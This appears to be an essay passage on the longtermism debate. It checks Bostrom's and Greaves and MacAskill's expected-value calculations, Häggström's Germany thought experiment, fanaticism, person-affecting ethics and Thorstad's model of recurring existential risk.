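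MacAskill's 2022 discussion of extreme warming shows why the word "directly" matters. In a passage quoted in Schliesser's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he says that seven to ten degrees of warming would do enormous harm to poor tropical countries and be "a colossal injustice", since they did least to cause it. He then says it is hard to see how even this could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. He may be right, but a collapse caused indirectly would be just as bad. The injustice does not affect his answer about collapse. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* accuses him of treating climate change and nuclear war as "bumps on the road".

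Scientists disagree about how much attention the worst cases deserve. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had badly neglected catastrophic warming. They suggested that it could set off wars, make several systems fail at once and weaken humanity's ability to recover from another disaster. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that climate researchers already relied too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Both could be right, since researchers can overuse one extreme scenario and still rarely study how societies fail. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8 degrees of warming this century under current policies, well below the range MacAskill discusses. That makes direct collapse less of a worry, but we can infer little from it about war or recovery.

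### Neglect and neglectedness

Another of Balwit's answers to the charge of neglect is that longtermists ask where a little extra money or effort would do the most good, which depends on how much other people are already doing. In 2021, when she wrote, philanthropists were giving $5–9 billion a year to climate work, and governments and companies were spending hundreds of billions. Longtermist causes received about $200 million, and nuclear security had no major funder. She thinks almost all longtermists would want society to spend much more on the climate.

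Since then, climate change has become less neglected by this measure. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated philanthropic giving to cut emissions at between $9.3 and $15.8 billion in 2023, and the Climate Policy Initiative estimated all climate finance that year at $1.9 trillion. By contrast, effective altruism lost one of its largest donors in 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX wiped out Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. The MacArthur Foundation, long a leading funder of nuclear security, made its last grants in that field in 2023.

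This is a good defence of how longtermists spend their own money, but only while others keep funding everything else. When the United States dismantled its foreign aid agency in 2025, for example, global health very quickly became more neglected. A longtermist who had passed over poverty because other causes were more neglected should then have reconsidered. Torres is attacking the argument from astronomical stakes, which would have given a longtermist no reason to reconsider.

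After his remark about "feel-good projects", Bostrom added that if reducing existential risk does many orders of magnitude more good, donors should concentrate on that. The philosopher Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian and a prominent supporter of effective altruism, quoted the passage in 2015 and called it "harsh language" for donations that help the global poor or reduce animal suffering. By 2021 he had a more substantial worry and, crediting Torres, wrote that looking at current problems through longtermism "can shrink those problems to almost nothing".

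The case for preventing large disasters may not depend on longtermism. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports doing more about nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Governments could act on that analysis without counting people not yet born, and the main reason to prevent such a disaster would then be the people it would kill.

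## Present lives weighed against tiny cuts in extinction risk

Work to prevent nuclear wars and pandemics protects both people alive now and people who may live later, so a longtermist who does it seldom has to choose between them. In Current Affairs, Torres imagines a case where Greaves and MacAskill must choose between two buttons. The first saves a million living people. The second very slightly raises the probability that 10¹⁴ people not yet born will come to exist. Torres says that on their view the two choices are morally equivalent, so they would have to flip a coin.

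The example comes from a sum in Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 paper on strong longtermism. They suppose that "only" 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, and that somebody lowers the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸:

**10¹⁴ future lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives**

The arithmetic is right, and Torres reports it fairly but omits that extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so the second button protects living people too. With 8 billion people alive, that protection amounts to only 80 expected lives, compared with the million saved by the first button, so almost all of the second button's value comes from people who do not exist.

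Greaves makes the general point more cautiously in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She writes that these catastrophes are so large that reducing their probability "by even a tiny amount could plausibly score very highly" in expected value.

### Bostrom's larger sum

Bostrom's 2013 paper contains two such calculations. In the first, he assumes 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth and finds that cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸, or one millionth of one percentage point, is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The arithmetic is correct, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ is 100 million.

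The second uses his estimate for a civilisation that spreads through space and runs minds on computers. Torres gives this as 10⁵⁴ conscious beings, but in the paper it is 10⁵⁴ *years* of experience, which Bostrom converts to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives the estimate a 1% chance of being right and considers a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He says that this is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which would be 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give far more:

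**10⁵² lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives**

The printed figure is ten billion times too small. Correcting it would only strengthen Bostrom's argument. But if an economist understated a country's debt by the same factor, readers would almost certainly notice. Intuition can't catch errors in numbers this large, which is a reason to be wary of acting on them.

Torres concludes that on Bostrom's figures the right thing is "obviously to sacrifice billions of living human beings". That goes beyond the calculation, which compares the value of two outcomes and doesn't cover what anyone may do to bring them about. Someone who presses the second button fails to save a million people, and most of us think killing a million people would be much worse.

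### The Germany case

Torres borrows a case from *Here Be Dragons* (2016), a book by the mathematical statistician Häggström. In it, the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity with it. Nobody knows who or where the lunatic is. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

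Whether the sum favours the strike depends on whose lives the president counts:

| Lives lost if humanity ends | One millionth of them | Compared with Germany's 84 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone now alive) | 8,000 | Far fewer |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 million | Slightly more |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 billion | About 120 times as many |

Belfield replied in 2021 that this is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, and that longtermists need not be consequentialists. The objection is certainly an old one, but the first row of the table suggests that it is more than that. A consequentialist who cared only about people now alive would refuse to bomb Germany by a very wide margin, and only counting future lives reverses that decision.

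Häggström wrote that he could find no clear flaw in Bostrom's reasoning, and he did not intend the case as a refutation. He said he was inclined to accept the reasoning in the abstract, but felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking it literally. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review of the book, reports that Häggström would not bomb Germany, because he thinks there are things one cannot do whatever the result of the calculation. He also called Bostrom's conclusion an "excellent pedagogical device" for showing that preventing existential catastrophe is even more important than people naively think.

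Torres has repeatedly cited Häggström's example in arguing against longtermism. In 2021 Häggström complained that Torres was citing his work in a way that gave "the misleading impression that I share his anti-longtermism view". The complaint had merit, because Torres's quotation left out the clause in which Häggström said he was inclined to accept the reasoning, though the Aeon essay does mention that he otherwise speaks favourably of longtermism. The force of the example doesn't depend on Häggström's opinions, and if anything it is more telling that a sympathiser felt the argument needed a limit.

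### Would a longtermist have to order the strike?

Torres quotes Bostrom's line that cutting existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit points out that the sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and that Bostrom is not even a consequentialist. She adds that philosophy papers, such as those on trolley problems, should not all be read as practical advice.

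Torres answers that this field, unlike most philosophy, aims to change what powerful people do. Torres is criticizing the view, not Bostrom himself, so it doesn't matter whether Bostrom would press the button if somebody he persuaded would. That is a fair answer about the logic, but it is weaker as a warning, because the danger depends on how many people hold the view without any limits.

Someone who accepts this calculation can still use it to object to the strike. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the expected number of lives saved exceeds the number of Germans killed by only 16 million. The strike would therefore do more harm than good if it also raised the risk of extinction by more than about one in six million. Even if the future were vastly larger, the strike would not be worthwhile if it added a risk of one in a million, since that is all the risk it removes. Destroying a country in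 the middle of a nuclear-armed alliance would surely add more than that.

This probably settles what a sensible longtermist president would do, but it gives a strange reason for doing it. The president would spare the 84 million Germans because killing them would be bad for the far future. Torres makes a similar complaint about another longtermist argument, saying that a theory has gone wrong if it implies we should kill babies, even if there are practical reasons not to.

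A more natural reason is that the Germans have a right not to be killed. Balwit says longtermist organisations warn against doing harm for good ends, and that many longtermists take several moral theories seriously at once, which tempers extreme conclusions. If the right is absolute, it rules out the strike. But many philosophers who believe in rights think that enough lives at stake can override them, and 10¹⁴ lives, let alone 10⁵², would pass almost any threshold. Greaves and MacAskill argue that other moral considerations lose weight as the stakes rise, though they apply this to choices such as where to give money. A defender of rights could reply that only lives saved count towards the threshold, not lives created, but this would concede much of what Torres argues.

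Balwit also argued in 2021 that longtermists seem unusually careful not to cause harm, since they give to charity, often avoid meat and work to prevent wars and pandemics. In 2023 a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, by then longtermism's most famous donor, of fraud. His former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit with his utilitarianism. Stealing from customers is very far from genocide, and ordinary greed or recklessness may explain a lot of it. Still, it is now harder to base a defence of longtermism on the good character of its supporters.

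### Are the probabilities really tiny?

Belfield also replies that the real choice is nothing like the one between the two buttons. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks good policies could reduce the risk by 1% to 10%. If we read the lower figure as 1% of Ord's one in six, and assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone, such policies would save about 13 million living people in expectation, which makes them worthwhile even without counting future generations.

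Belfield is describing what governments could achieve together, though, and a single donor can achieve much less. According to Torres, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that every $100 spent on making superintelligent AI safe does as much good as saving a trillion lives, if 10²⁴ people could exist in the future. Dividing a trillion by 10²⁴ implies that $100 cuts extinction risk by one in a trillion. Among people now alive, that saves an expected 0.008 lives per $100, or one life for about $12,500. The best global health charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. On these figures, the donation is respectable but not outstanding if we count only the living, and its astronomical advantage depends on counting future people.

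Fanaticism is philosophers' term for letting a tiny probability of enormous value outweigh any certain, moderate good. Longtermists have worried about this for years. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom himself described an unarmed mugger who gets a wallet by promising an absurdly large reward. However little the victim believes him, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Balwit complains that Torres cites one paper that defends fanaticism and ignores several that treat it as a serious problem.

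The obvious solution, rejecting fanaticism, has difficult theoretical consequences, which Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Suppose you can save a million people for certain, but you are offered a 99% chance of saving ten million instead, which looks better. The next trade reduces that chance by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of people by ten again. After about 1,830 trades, you have roughly a one-in-100-million chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. If every trade was an improvement, you should prefer this to saving a million people for certain. To avoid that conclusion, you must refuse one of the trades, however large the extra reward, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

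Ignoring very small probabilities is no easier to defend. If a million donors each cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸, together they would cut it by one percentage point. Yet each donor who followed this rule would treat their own contribution as worthless.

Torres argues that if humanity has any chance of escaping the death of the universe, the number of future people might be infinite, and longtermists should use infinity in their calculations. But then every action with any chance of helping would have the same infinite value, and the method couldn't rank those actions. This is a real problem for anyone who uses unlimited expected-value reasoning, longtermist or not.

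I find it hard to see how anyone could base everyday decisions on such calculations. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that every time he crosses a street he probably has more than a 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and that on some of Bostrom's estimates even a 10⁻³⁰ chance means trillions of expected deaths.

He still gives serious weight to a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone alive, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he doesn't treat the calculation as decisive by itself. He now considers longtermism "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

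Shulman and Thornley argue similarly about government policy. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it supports preventing catastrophes but would also require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for minuscule cuts in risk. Their alternative starts from Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war over a century. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people or more, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

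The estimates are uncertain, especially the one for AI, but they could be several times too high and still justify a lot of spending. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics. A government that committed to it would have no reason to bomb Germany. It would also have given up strong longtermism as a guide to policy, which is most of what Torres is asking for.

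### A death and a non-birth

Torres would reject the second button even if its probabilities were large. The sum assumes that failing to create a happy person is as bad as losing an existing one, apart from the grief and other harm that a death causes. Torres compares the death of a best friend with the non-birth of "Jack", who might have been born two decades ago, and says the two losses are "in an entirely different universe".

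Torres also alters the trolley problem. One person is on the side track and the main track is empty, but if the trolley stays on the main track, five people who might have been born never will be. Someone who thinks only about total wellbeing should apparently divert the trolley and kill the one person, which most people would find monstrous.

Balwit asks us to imagine that everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. The living would suffer, and she thinks there would be a further loss because nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Torres denies any further loss, since people who never exist can't miss anything.

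Both examples are persuasive, and you can accept both. You can think it sad if humanity fades away without thinking that each missing birth is equivalent to a death. If a missing birth counts for one hundredth as much as a death, the second button is worth 10,000 lives, and the first is the better choice. But a large enough estimate of the future population can outweigh any fixed discount. With 10²⁴ future people instead of 10¹⁴, the second button is again worth far more than the first.

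A person-affecting view is safer, because it gives no weight at all to the happiness of people who would otherwise never exist. It has well-known problems of its own:

- **Who is harmed?** Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom and when they have children. If we burn fossil fuels for another century, the people living in 2300 will mostly be different individuals from those who would have lived had we stopped. As long as their lives are worth living, the damaged climate is not worse for *them*. This is awkward for Torres, who wants us to make sacrifices for exactly these people.
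- **Miserable lives.** Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to create a child who will only suffer. If that child's suffering is a reason against creating them, why isn't a happy child's joy a reason in favour?
- **Inconsistent rankings.** Suppose we can create nobody, create Ann with a decent life, or create Ann with a wonderful life. If creating a happy person is neither better nor worse than not doing so, both versions of Ann's life seem exactly as good as no Ann. Yet the wonderful life is clearly better than the decent one.

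There are replies to each. Torres could say, for instance, that leaving people a ruined climate violates their rights even if they owe their existence to it. But total utilitarians face a problem too, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Their view implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than billions of people with excellent ones. Balwit says philosophers generally agree that every view in this area has highly counterintuitive implications, so one strange result can't refute either longtermism or Torres's view.

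### Is the future that large?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants longtermists their ethics and questions their numbers. The simplest model in his *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk, r, of a catastrophe that ends everything. Humanity gets a century's value only if it survives that century. It survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

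**v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r**

If r is Ord's one in six in every century, the whole future is worth only 5v.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If we survive, we get this century's v plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore:

**fr × v/r = fv**

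Even if we eliminated all of this century's risk (f = 1), we would gain only one century's worth of value, which may be a great deal but isn't astronomical. Thorstad's result is uncomfortable for longtermists because many of them stress how high the risk is, and a high risk that recurs every century leaves very little future to protect.

The usual reply is that the risk will not recur. Ord and others think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. The second button shows how much depends on this. Assume that 10 billion people live in each century:

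| Risk in each later century | Expected lives if we survive this one | Value of the second button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 60 billion | 600 lives |
| 1 in 100 | 10¹² | 10,000 lives |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10¹⁴ | 1 million lives |
| 1 in a million | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |

Greaves and MacAskill's million lives appear only in the third row, where the risk falls more than 1,600-fold from Ord's figure and stays there for about a million years. If the risk remains at one in six per century, even a total utilitarian should press the first button. The fall also has to come soon, because ten more centuries at one in six would leave humanity with only a 16% chance of reaching safety.

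Longtermists have suggested several reasons to expect such a fall. People may become wiser, or settle other planets so that no single disaster reaches everyone. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell model a society that spends more on safety as it grows richer, so that risk first rises and then declines. Bostrom, as Torres quotes him, hopes that a friendly superintelligence would remove most natural risks and many man-made ones. Each of these could happen and still leave humanity far short of near-perfect safety for thousands of centuries. Distant settlements, for example, might not protect anyone from a hostile AI.

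However, a longtermist doesn't have to be confident that the risk will fall that far. A 1% chance that it falls to one in a million still makes the second button worth about a million lives. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts expected value without limits, but it makes the case depend on an unlikely, enormously valuable future, which revives the worry about fanaticism.

The debate was still open in 2025 and 2026, and the two sides were not neatly opposed. Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. In January 2026, *Beyond Existential Risk* argued against focusing exclusively on existential risk, on the grounds that this would make sense only if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, and they are not. Thorstad's model unexpectedly gives that argument some support. With a constant risk of one in six, making every future century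 1% better would be worth 0.05v, five times as much as removing 1% of this century's risk. But both gains are small, and neither could be astronomical unless the risk fell.
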